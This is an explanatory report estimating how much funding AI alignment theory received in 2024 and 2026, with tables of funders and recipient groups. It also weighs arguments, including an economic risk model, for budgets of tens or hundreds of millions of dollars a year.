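Ammann, the PIBBSS co-founder, replaced Dalrymple as director in spring 2026. Her new plan for the programme, also called *Safeguarded AI*, gives a technical and a political reason for the change. The original programme was meant to help persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so she wants to use the tools to make society more resilient instead.

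She also lists as an unanswered question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030. The tools let people use AI without trusting it blindly, but how much the AI helps them still depends on how well aligned it is. Safeguarded AI therefore now relies partly on other people's progress in alignment, and counting all of its £59 million as funding for alignment theory would be a serious exaggeration.

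ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and the agency has already allocated all the money for tools and theory. It still takes proposals in cybersecurity, but it wants teams that can build production software with machine-checked proofs. Someone who studies goals, learning or debate in the abstract would have little chance of funding.

### Schmidt Sciences and American public money

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, founded in 2024, announced an AI safety programme for researchers. By July it had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). That is about $370,000 each, less than the Alignment Project's average of about $600,000. If a quarter of the money went to theory, that would be $2.5 million, slightly more than Tallinn's 2025 round recommended for groups that mainly do theory.

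Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the Alignment Project, and some people are involved with both. Schmidt Sciences has supported Bengio's safety research. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who sits on OpenAI's board, has a Schmidt grant and advises the Alignment Project.

The White House called for public funding of similar research a week before the Alignment Project launched, as Transformer reported. American theorists have obtained public money from Britain. Five of the six projects in the table above have at least one leader at an American university.

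### Why companies fund outside theory

OpenAI's gift of £5.6 million ($7.5 million) would pay for about 12 projects of average size. OpenAI says it made the gift partly because AI companies have no special advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work, which outsiders can do without the newest models or a great deal of computing. It considers AI companies best placed to do research that needs both.

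OpenAI's other reason for funding outside research is that its own approach may fail. It acknowledges that today's main methods may stop working as AI becomes more capable, and that fundamental breakthroughs may change what the alignment problem looks like. If the company's own research all depended on the same assumptions, it would be little help then, but outside groups working from different assumptions might still have something useful.

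This is a good argument for funding theory, and it would justify far more than $7.5 million. Judging by the amount, OpenAI seems to regard outside theory as a modest supplement to its own research. Irving values independent work more highly. When he left DeepMind for AISI, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls that view "a bad take" and blames it partly on groupthink in the companies.

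OpenAI says it has no influence on which projects receive grants. That is credible in this case, because it joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and its money allowed UK AISI to fund more of them. The project's general rules, however, let each backer score applications by its own criteria. They also allow restrictions on publication, which the parties settle case by case, so a theorist whose results might embarrass a company has reason to find out which backer is paying.

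Most of the companies' joint funding for outsiders goes to subjects other than alignment theory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports research through its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, following funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content, none of which naturally covers alignment theory.

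### Working with public money

Public funders are not always slower than private donors. The Alignment Project planned to decide eight to ten weeks after its deadline, but UK AISI announced the winners three months later than planned.

| Funding | Time | Who can receive it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Nearly 7 months from launch to announcement | Organisations that employ the lead researcher | A set project, usually paid in arrears |
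| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 6 to 8 months | Charities, or individuals through a charity | General support for most theory groups |
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution grant | 6 weeks from first conversation to confirmation | A new nonprofit | $108 million, and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing |

Payment terms differ more than speed does. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that grantees normally spend their own money first and claim it back each month, after reporting on agreed milestones. A university can easily do this, but a group with $30,000 in the bank, as Simplex once had, could not pay two researchers for long while it waited. UK AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

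Milestones also suit experiments better than theory. An experimenter can promise to test three models by June, but a theorist may find after two months that the theorem they planned to prove is false. That finding can be valuable even though it wasn't planned. If a team can't finish its project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the team has a valid reason.

The lead researcher needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole project, so most doctoral students can take part but not lead. Independent researchers can apply, and UK AISI may find an organisation to receive the money for them. Career changers without evidence of relevant work are unlikely to succeed, and the LTFF is a better choice for them.

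Established academics find public money easier to get than private money. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call discouraged most people from proposing new conceptual work, and SFF's evaluators often rely on what they already know about applicants from the alignment community. An economist at Yale with no history in that community can satisfy UK AISI's criteria with a good proposal and an academic record. Public funders have therefore brought in people whom private donors had mostly not reached.

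UK AISI's grants may not keep researchers in alignment theory. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the others, so a professor can finish a paper and then return to other subjects. The grants can also pay doctoral students who work on a project, but only while it lasts, which is too short to cover a four-year doctorate in alignment theory.

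## How much does theory research receive in all?

Theory research probably received between $17 million and $66 million in 2026, depending on which groups count as theory. In 2024 it received between $4 million and $14 million. No funder publishes a total, so these estimates come from the recipients' accounts where those exist, and from staff numbers and salaries where they don't. Figures for AI safety as a whole are easier to find, but they differ, often by a factor of two or more.

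### Why totals disagree

Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024 was $28 million in 22tom's count, $63.6 million in a broader count of its AI safety grants, and $168 million in Coefficient Giving's own later figure. The three figures cover different subjects, and the funder's public database was incomplete.

Grant databases usually record the full amount of a multi-year grant on the date it was awarded. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million grant to ARC in November 2022 was meant to last two years, but a yearly total based on award dates counts all of it in 2022. In a small field, one such grant can make funding seem to rise and then fall sharply while the recipient's budget hardly changes.

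Totals can also count the same money twice when one funder gives to another. The LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and gave away $6.7 million, so adding up both funders' grants overstates what researchers received. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

Many grants are missing from the databases or appear late. The LTFF's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but its payout chart has 823 grants worth $35.5 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving's database still left out the $160 million for Resolution months after the announcement. The database's 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two relevant funds also fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, probably because staff changed the dates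 or categories of some grants.

Grant databases also have no agreed label for theory, and a general support grant to a group that does both theory and other work has no obvious category. The nine agendas in Shallow Review, which define the narrow count, are categories for papers and research programmes, not grants.

### Funding for all of AI safety

The main funders' grants for 2024 add up to about $111 million. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million, and the National Science Foundation $10 million. OpenAI gave $9.9 million through a one-off programme of grants to outsiders. The rest came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a few others. The total excludes research inside AI companies and most university research.

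Funding had been uneven until then. The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022 and closed when FTX went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety that year, more than twice what it gave in 2024.

Forecasts have been even less reliable. One forecast for 2024 was $189 million, including $30 million for research inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, neither of which is in the $111 million. But it also expected $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, which gave about $5 million.

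Manifund lists 13 funders, with how much each gave in 2025 and is likely to give in 2026. The amounts are for AI safety in general, including policy and training, and many are guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
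| Astralis Foundation | Not stated | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| **Sum** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |

The 2026 sum is more than three times the 2025 sum but much less certain. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity. By mid-October, its database listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Resolution's grant and two others missing from the database add at least $240 million, bringing the documented total to a little over half of the $1 billion.

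The estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, shows how unreliable such figures can be. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million by doubling six months of growth in its published running total. The estimate is now $200 million, a target from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down.

Double counting matters less here. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, gets some of its money from Coefficient Giving. The LTFF put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Even if Coefficient Giving funded all of BlueDot's grants, these overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1 per cent of the 2026 sum.

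The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63.1 million, more than twice the top of its estimate, because Moskovitz joined Tallinn and funded $29 million of it. The LTFF closed in August 2026 and was replaced by a new Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $0.9 million. The public database shows only $1.2 million in LTFF grants for 2025, compared with $5 million to $6 million a year previously, so individual theorists had lost much of their usual funding well before the LTFF closed.

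Most of the new money comes from funders with other priorities. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, focuses on biological and cyber defences, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis, a British nonprofit, favours international cooperation and building up the field in Europe and Asia. None of the three names theory as a priority, though theorists could fit into parts of their programmes.

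Manifund also runs *Trace* (2026), a database of individual grants that combines funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' own disclosures. It listed $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants when it launched in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 by 1 November. These totals cover all years. Much of the increase probably comes from records and estimates that Manifund added after the launch, since $700 million would be an unusually large amount for donors to give in two or three months.

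Trace includes some grants for animal welfare and other causes, because Manifund copied whole databases from funders that support several causes. AI assigned most of the subject labels, which may be wrong. For funders that publish little, Trace contains lump-sum guesses. For example, it lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund over its lifetime, but identifies individual grants for only 9 per cent of that. Trace is therefore useful for looking up who has funded a particular theory group, but unreliable for estimating total funding for theory.

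### What the theory groups spend

Adding up what theory groups spend each year avoids much of this trouble. A group's spending includes each donor's money once, whether or not the donor published the grant, and includes a multi-year grant only as the group uses it. But few theory groups publish accounts.

MIRI's spending on research is a misleading measure of its spending on theory. Its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) records $3.25 million of spending on research that year, down from $5.10 million in 2023. But its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes the research programme as technical work that serves AI governance, and all three publications it names are about evaluations or the verification of international agreements.

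MIRI still had an agent foundations team in early 2024, but announced in June that it and the team were parting ways (MIRI 2024). If MIRI spent its research budget evenly over the year, it spent about $1.6 million in the first half, and theory can hardly have received more than that. A third of that, about $0.5 million, is a reasonable low estimate.

MIRI's research spending fell again, to $1.76 million in 2025, while its outreach spending doubled to $3.80 million, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. In early 2026 it received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor as well as Moskovitz's $10 million. It now plans to work on communications and governance, so its theory spending in 2026 will probably be close to zero. Counting MIRI as a theory group would therefore overstate the field's income by nearly $13 million.

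Any estimate based on ARC's total expenses also has to subtract a grant that did not pay for ARC's own mathematics. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* reports that ARC made one grant in 2024, of $4.5 million, and held $3.7 million in assets at the end of the year, half as much as a year earlier. The grant probably went to METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and that had split off from ARC.

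For ARC and most other groups, staff numbers give a better estimate. MIRI spent a total of about $1.50 for every dollar of salaries in 2024, and that ratio is a rough guide for other groups. If ARC had 5 to 8 people in 2024 with average salaries of $200,000 to $250,000, it spent $1.5 million to $3 million. For 2026, 8 to 15 people at $250,000 to $300,000 would cost $3 million to $6.8 million. ARC was expanding, but it has not published its current headcount, so the upper figure could be too high.

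Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people distributing Manifund's money, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). In 2024, a staff of 6 to 12 at $100,000 each would have cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Timaeus had about 20 people in 2026 before it merged with Resolution, and half a year of their work probably cost $1.5 million to $2.4 million.

Simplex had two staff when it first looked for funding. With two to four people at $100,000 each, it would have spent $0.3 million to $0.6 million in 2024. It is now the Astera Institute's main AI safety grantee. With 8 to 15 people at $150,000 to $200,000 each, it would spend $1.8 million to $4.5 million in 2026. Neither Simplex nor Astera publishes the budget, so this is one of the weaker estimates.

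Only the wide count includes PIBBSS and Iliad, which train and support theorists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation of $1 million for PIBBSS, most of it in matching money, suggests a 2026 budget of at least that much. Iliad now also makes research grants, but has not published how much it gives. Estimates of $1 million to $3 million for each organization allow for staff, teaching and other donors.

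If the $108 million base of Resolution's grant is spread evenly over three years from July 2026, it provides $18 million for the second half of 2026, or $27 million if spread over two years. The conditional $52 million would add little in those six months, when Resolution is still hiring. If it employs an average of 40 people during that time, even $18 million is $0.9 million per person-year, so actual spending may be near or below $18 million.

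Perhaps a third to a half of Resolution's work belongs to the nine agendas in the narrow count. That share clearly includes agent foundations and the complexity theory behind debate, but it excludes singular learning theory, most of the persona research, many of the experiments and much of the engineering.

Funding for university researchers accounts for most of the other growth. In 2024 the National Science Foundation and OpenAI's one-off programme together gave about $20 million, mostly for experiments. If 5 to 10 per cent went to theory, that would be $1 million to $2 million. In 2026 the largest source is the Alignment Project, whose theory grants are worth roughly $9 million to $18 million. If the recipients spend two thirds of that by December, that comes to $6 million to $12 million for the year.

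Funding for independent researchers and very small groups is the hardest to track. The 2024 estimate assumes that 10 to 30 per cent of the LTFF's grants went to theory, and adds funding for Kosoy's work and for a few people with other donors. The 2026 estimate starts from the $1.7 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended for such recipients, including CORAL. It then allows for that fund's larger 2026 round, ARIA's grants, and a fund for research on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction). The corrigibility fund had awarded about $207,000 in grants and prizes by the end of September.

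| Recipient | 2024, $ million | 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 1.5–3.0 | 3.0–6.8 |
| MIRI's theory work | 0.5–1.6 | 0 |
| Independent researchers and very small groups | 0.8–2.5 | 2.0–5.0 |
| University projects | 1.0–2.0 | 6.0–12.0 |
| Resolution, work on the nine agendas | – | 6.0–13.5 |
| **Narrow count** | **3.8–9.1** | **17.0–37.3** |
| Resolution, everything else | – | 12.0–13.5 |
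| Timaeus, until the merger | 0.9–1.8 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Simplex | 0.3–0.6 | 1.8–4.5 |
| PIBBSS | 0.5–1.5 | 1.0–3.0 |
| Iliad | 0.1–0.3 | 1.0–3.0 |
| Other mixed groups | 0.3–1.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
| **Wide count** | **5.9–14.3** | **35.3–65.7** |

The extremes are unlikely, because every estimate would have to be too high or too low at once. The table leaves out professors' ordinary salaries, the alignment team inside UK AISI and most of ARIA's mathematical projects, which have little to do with alignment. It also leaves out Tsimerman's institute, whose first semester starts in 2027.

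On either count, funding for theory grew fourfold to sixfold in two years. Resolution accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the wide total in 2026 despite operating for only half the year. Its base grant alone would provide $36 million to $54 million in a full year, so theory funding could rise much further in 2027 without new donors.

Theory funding started from a very low level. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists $8.2 million of expenses in 2024 for METR, an evaluation group, which is about as much as the high estimate for the whole narrow field. MIRI alone spent $7.7 million in 2020, and although not all of that went to theory, the field may well have been smaller in 2024 than it was then.

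### How many theorists are there?

At CORAL's cost of about $200,000 per researcher, the 2024 totals would have paid for roughly 20 to 45 people on the narrow count and 30 to 70 on the wide one.

Counted by employer, the narrow total for late 2026 is about 45 to 100 people. Resolution probably has 40 to 60 staff, of whom 13 to 30 work on the nine agendas if the proportions above are right. ARC may have 8 to 15. The money for independent researchers and very small groups would support 10 to 25 people, and the 15 to 30 theory projects in the Alignment Project might each employ the equivalent of one full-time person. Adding the other staff at Resolution, together with Simplex, PIBBSS, Iliad and the other mixed groups, brings the wide total to about 95 to 175, including engineers, support staff and fellows on short visits.

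The number of published papers is consistent with a field of this size. Shallow Review lists 65 papers across the nine agendas. Agent foundations, natural abstractions and the theory of how powerful AI would behave have ten each, but heuristic explanations has only five and asymptotic guarantees only four.

Funding has grown faster than the number of researchers, because much of the new spending goes to salaries in Berkeley and computing. The field has also lost track of some researchers it already had. Several former members of MIRI's team set up the Agent Foundations Field Network as a new base for themselves, but it raised relatively little, and people mostly kept applying for funding individually.

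### Theory's share of the total

Theory's share depends on which total it is compared with, and on whether that total measures awards or spending.

| Total for AI safety | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, main funders' grants: $111 million | 3–8% | 5–13% |
| 2024, with Coefficient Giving's later figure: $216 million | 2–4% | 3–7% |
| 2026, expected awards: $1,852 million | 1–2% | 2–4% |
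| 2026, if recipients spend half of the awards: $926 million | 2–4% | 4–7% |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is more complete than the public database. Many of the large awards in 2026 are also for several years, so recipients will spend only part of the money by December. By this comparison, theory receives a few per cent of AI safety funding. Funding for theory has grown quickly, but its share is roughly the same as two years ago because other AI safety funding has grown quickly too.

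Counting Resolution's whole $160 million in 2026 would raise theory's share of awards, under the wide definition, to about 10 per cent. That figure measures what funders promised during the year, not how much of the field's work is theory, so a lower share in 2027 would not by itself mean that theory research had collapsed.

### Theory inside the frontier labs

These figures exclude research that AI companies pay for internally, and no lab publishes a budget for theory. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but doesn't break the total down by type.

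A rough calculation from around 2023 put the value of all safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the number of safety researchers by their average pay, then doubled the result to cover computing and other costs. If theory made up 5% of the $32 million, these companies spent $1.6 million a year on it. Safety teams and salaries have grown a lot since then, so the calculation is a poor guide to current spending.

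The best evidence on how much of the labs' safety research is theoretical is the opinion of Irving and Resolution's other founders that it is mostly experimental. They have an interest in saying so, since it is part of their case for a separate organisation. Even if they are right, a few theorists at the labs could add substantially to the total. Ten who each cost a lab $1 million a year would add $10 million, between a quarter and three fifths of the narrow total for 2026.

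### Compared with spending on AI development

Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. That is about 450 to 850 times the wide estimate for theory in all of 2026. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic may spend the money over several years and some of it will pay for safety research. But this was only one round at one company, and the other frontier labs also have large budgets.

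## Why has it been argued that theory needs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year?

The founders of Resolution set the clearest public funding target for theory. At launch, they wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million, and to prepare to raise at least ten times as much if Resolution could successfully explore many lines of research in parallel. They did not say how long the money should last. If spent over two to three years, the initial sum would provide $33 million to $75 million a year, and ten times as much would provide $330 million to $750 million a year.

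These are one organisation's fundraising goals, so they are an imperfect guide to what the whole field needs. They leave out groups such as ARC and Simplex, which Resolution says are also growing. They also include money for experiments and engineering, which would not count as theory if another organisation did the work.

Most of the larger sum would have to pay for computing. If Resolution spent $1 billion over three years with a staff of 80, that would be $4.2 million per person each year, more than four times the top of its research pay scale. The founders think theory makes heavy spending on AI worthwhile because it helps people decide which of the many directions an AI could explore are promising. They write that a proof is worth a thousand experiments, and even an incomplete one is worth hundreds. Those numbers are rhetorical, but the larger sum makes sense only if a proof is worth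 many experiments and AI systems can do much of the research.

Other supporters of theory have been less specific. In an interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, Hoogland estimated that donors give about half a billion dollars a year to AI safety, and that AI companies' own spending brings the total to about a billion. He did not say how much theory should get. Some people who want to automate theory complain that almost nobody is building tools that could turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety, but their complaint is more about the missing tools than about how much funding the field needs.

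Much larger figures, of up to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, are for AI safety as a whole. Supporters of theory can make four main arguments for a large theory budget, some of which start from these figures.

### Trying many approaches at once

Nobody knows which line of theory will work, and there may be too little time to try them one after another. If each took three years to test, ten would take 30 years. Funders who think powerful AI could arrive within a few years therefore have reason to pay for all ten now.

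Similar reasoning lay behind OpenAI's gift for outside research and the grant that Kidd explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS*.

The cost follows from the number of teams. Ten teams of ten people would cost $30 million a year at $300,000 per person per year. They would cost $90 million a year at $900,000 per person, which is roughly what Resolution's base grant provides annually if it lasts two years.

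The extra teams help more if they would fail for different reasons. The table below extends the earlier example of Resolution's six programmes, each with an illustrative 10 per cent chance of success. The middle column assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. The last column assumes a 50 per cent chance that a shared obstacle, such as a lack of time, defeats them all, and gives each approach a 20 per cent chance of success otherwise.

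| Number of approaches | Chance that at least one succeeds, if independent | Chance with a possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

Going from ten approaches to 20 adds 23 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent, but only 5 if they may share an obstacle. The second ten teams would cost as much as the first ten. Shared obstacles are likely, since most approaches need AI companies to adopt their results and several rely on AI to do much of the work.

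The number of distinct approaches also limits how much funding the argument can justify. The nine agendas in the narrow count, plus the work of Timaeus and Simplex, make eleven. Funding a full team for each would cost roughly $30 million to $100 million a year. Spending several hundred million would require many more distinct approaches, much larger teams, or much more computing for each team.

Resolution's founders have a different argument for breadth, which is that partial results can fill gaps in one another. For example, learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach in a debate between AI systems, and specialists in other parts of complexity theory may be able to settle conjectures from research on heuristic arguments.

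If the founders are right about this, a donor who funds only debate or only learning theory may achieve very little, which is a reason to fund the whole set. But the approaches are then less useful as backups for one another. If a solution needs two results, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting both is 4 per cent.

### What other mathematical sciences cost

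Another argument is that alignment theory should have funding comparable to that of established mathematical sciences because it is at least as important. Society pays for those sciences even when the benefits are distant and uncertain.

One comparison is with theoretical physics in the United States, to which a single donor, the Leinweber Foundation, has given $90 million, according to Physics World's *Leinweber Foundation ploughs $90m into US theoretical physics*. That is more than the high estimate of all funding for alignment theory in 2026, which is $66 million. Larry Leinweber justified the gift partly by the technologies that theoretical physics makes possible, although nobody can plan when they will arrive.

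The Leinweber gift is a one-off, so it doesn't give a yearly budget to aim for. Theoretical physics also has long-established departments, doctoral programmes and journals, and physicists broadly agree on what counts as a good result. Part of the money will turn an existing centre into an institute. Alignment theory has few such centres to expand, and its researchers still disagree about which definitions to use.

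The comparison therefore shows that spending $100 million on an important branch of theory would not be extravagant, but not that alignment theory could turn the money into results as well as physics can. By contrast, supporters of agent foundations have often recommended it because mathematics is cheap compared with experiments on large models.

### Keeping up with AI development

AI safety also receives very little compared with AI development. On the podcast, Hsu said that spending on data centres and on training and running models would come to about 2 per cent of US GDP in 2026. He estimated that this is slightly more than the country spent on railways during the nineteenth-century railway boom. The only larger example he could find was nuclear weapons in the early 1950s, which may have taken 3 or 4 per cent.

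US GDP is about $31 trillion, so 2 per cent of it is roughly $620 billion. On the wide count, alignment theory received about $1 for every $9,000 to $18,000 spent on building and running AI.

People who find this gap alarming often propose that a fixed share of AI research budgets go to safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a third. A company with a research budget of $30 billion would then spend $10 billion on safety, more than five times what Manifund expects all its listed donors to award in 2026.

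The current share is probably far below a third. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, 2025) quotes an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. That estimate measures papers rather than money, and companies may do safety work that they never publish, but it would take a very large amount of unpublished work to bring the share near a third.

A fixed ratio is easy to understand and check, and it raises safety funding automatically as spending on AI development grows. But it is a poor guide to how much safety work is needed. If the price of chips doubled, a company's research budget might rise by billions of dollars without making alignment any harder. Much of the $620 billion also pays for buildings, electricity and chips, and theorists need far less of these per person.

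Resolution's founders say that developers are building superintelligence with more resources and faster feedback than academics or small nonprofits have, so they want to give careful research a "fair(er) fight". Their version of the argument is better because it ties the budget to specific things researchers need, such as AI tokens and chips, and a funder can check whether buying them would speed up the work.

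### The size of the possible loss

The argument that produces the largest figures starts from what people would lose if AI killed everyone. If that loss is enormous and money can make it less likely, even a small reduction in the risk is worth spending a lot on.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked this out with the methods that governments use for safety rules. US agencies treat preventing one death as worth about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, which was about $85,000 when Jones (2025) wrote *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

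Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people at risk, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount, but the response to Covid-19 shows that people accept large costs to reduce a risk of this size.

#### The model

In Jones's model, a person divides their income between consumption now and spending that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. At the best division, the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much to them as the last dollar they consume. This gives

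*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where

- *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk;
- *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent;
- *δ* is the probability of catastrophe;
- *v* is the value of the rest of the person's life, divided by what they consume in a year.

Jones takes *v* to be about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. He uses a risk of 1 per cent over the next two decades, and assumes that 1 per cent more spending would make the risk smaller by 0.01 per cent of its size. Then

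0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of their income.

His full model also allows for diminishing returns. In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

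Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, then repeated the exercise with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Average best share of GDP | Cases favouring at least 1% of GDP | Cases favouring no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of up to 2%, counting only people alive now | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| The same risk, also counting as many future people as are alive now | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
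| Risk of up to 10%, counting only people alive now | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In most cases, the optimal budget is very large. Fewer than 2 per cent of the cases in any row have an optimal budget above zero but below 1 per cent of GDP. For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Dave Gilson's account of the research for Stanford's business school (2026). The optimal budget is zero when the risk is very low or when money does little to reduce it. For instance, it is zero when the risk is one in a thousand and the other inputs stay at their main values.

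#### A problem with the arithmetic

The recommended shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and removes two thirds of the half of the risk that can be removed. Jones calculates that removing all of that half would be worth only 0.6 of a year's income to the person paying.

This seems to be because the March 2025 version of the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If the cost of all ten years is counted, the best amount to spend in the main case becomes zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. The simple formula needs the same correction, which reduces its answer from 1.8 per cent of income to about 0.18 per cent a year for ten years. Its answer stays above zero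 because the formula takes the effectiveness of spending as given.

The case for large budgets depends more on a high estimate of the risk than Jones suggests. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. With the other inputs unchanged, a 5 per cent risk would still justify spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year in the corrected model. Even 0.18 per cent of US GDP is about $56 billion, or 30 times what Manifund's listed funders expect to award for AI safety in 2026.

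#### Other doubts about the loss argument

The model's most important input, how much spending would reduce the risk, has the least evidence behind it. Jones assumes a range, but nobody has measured it. The size of the danger is also an input. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Someone who doubts that can enter a much lower risk and get an optimal spending of zero.

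Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion to Jones with a different model. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimate. But they assume that the payment would ensure a good outcome, which no research programme can guarantee.

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a summary of Jones's paper, raised another objection. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) Some charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who values every life equally has far cheaper ways to save lives than $10 million each. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing American policymakers, who have to use the government's value for American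 lives. That is a good defence of the calculation as advice to a government, but less so as advice to a private donor, who can give to any cause.

Some people would raise the figures much further by counting all the generations that would never be born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley advise governments against relying on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

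#### What this means for $100 million a year

The same method can show how much theory would have to reduce the risk to justify its funding. Suppose theory receives $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The $1 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.4 million.

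The comparison with charity requires more of theory. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion given to charity could save 200,000 people. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the same money spent on theory would have to lower the risk by about one in 41,000 to save as many people on average.

Many people who take the risk seriously would expect theory to do better than that. But nobody can reliably tell whether a research programme reduces the risk by one in 41,000, by ten times as much or not at all. Experiments on language models, computer security and work on international treaties could also pass the same test. The size of the loss is a good reason to spend money on preventing it, but funders can't use it to choose between kinds of work.

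### From AI safety to theory

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* that funders should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety as a whole over the next two or three years. He thinks powerful AI may arrive soon and that funders have been far too cautious for the past five years. He wants them to pay better salaries and let organisations grow faster, but he doesn't think that would use enough money in the time available. He sees having AI systems do safety research on a large scale as the obvious way to spend more.

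He would release the money in stages, as in this example.

| Stage | Grant | For computing or for running the AI system | For staff and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method can grow | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Expand it | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Run it on a large scale | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million |

Before each increase, the researchers would have to show that more spending had improved safety on a measure they had agreed on with the funder. For example, they might count the clearly dangerous concepts that an automated search finds inside a model, with a human expert checking their quality. If the method kept working, the three grants would total $127 million, and the third might follow the second within a few months.

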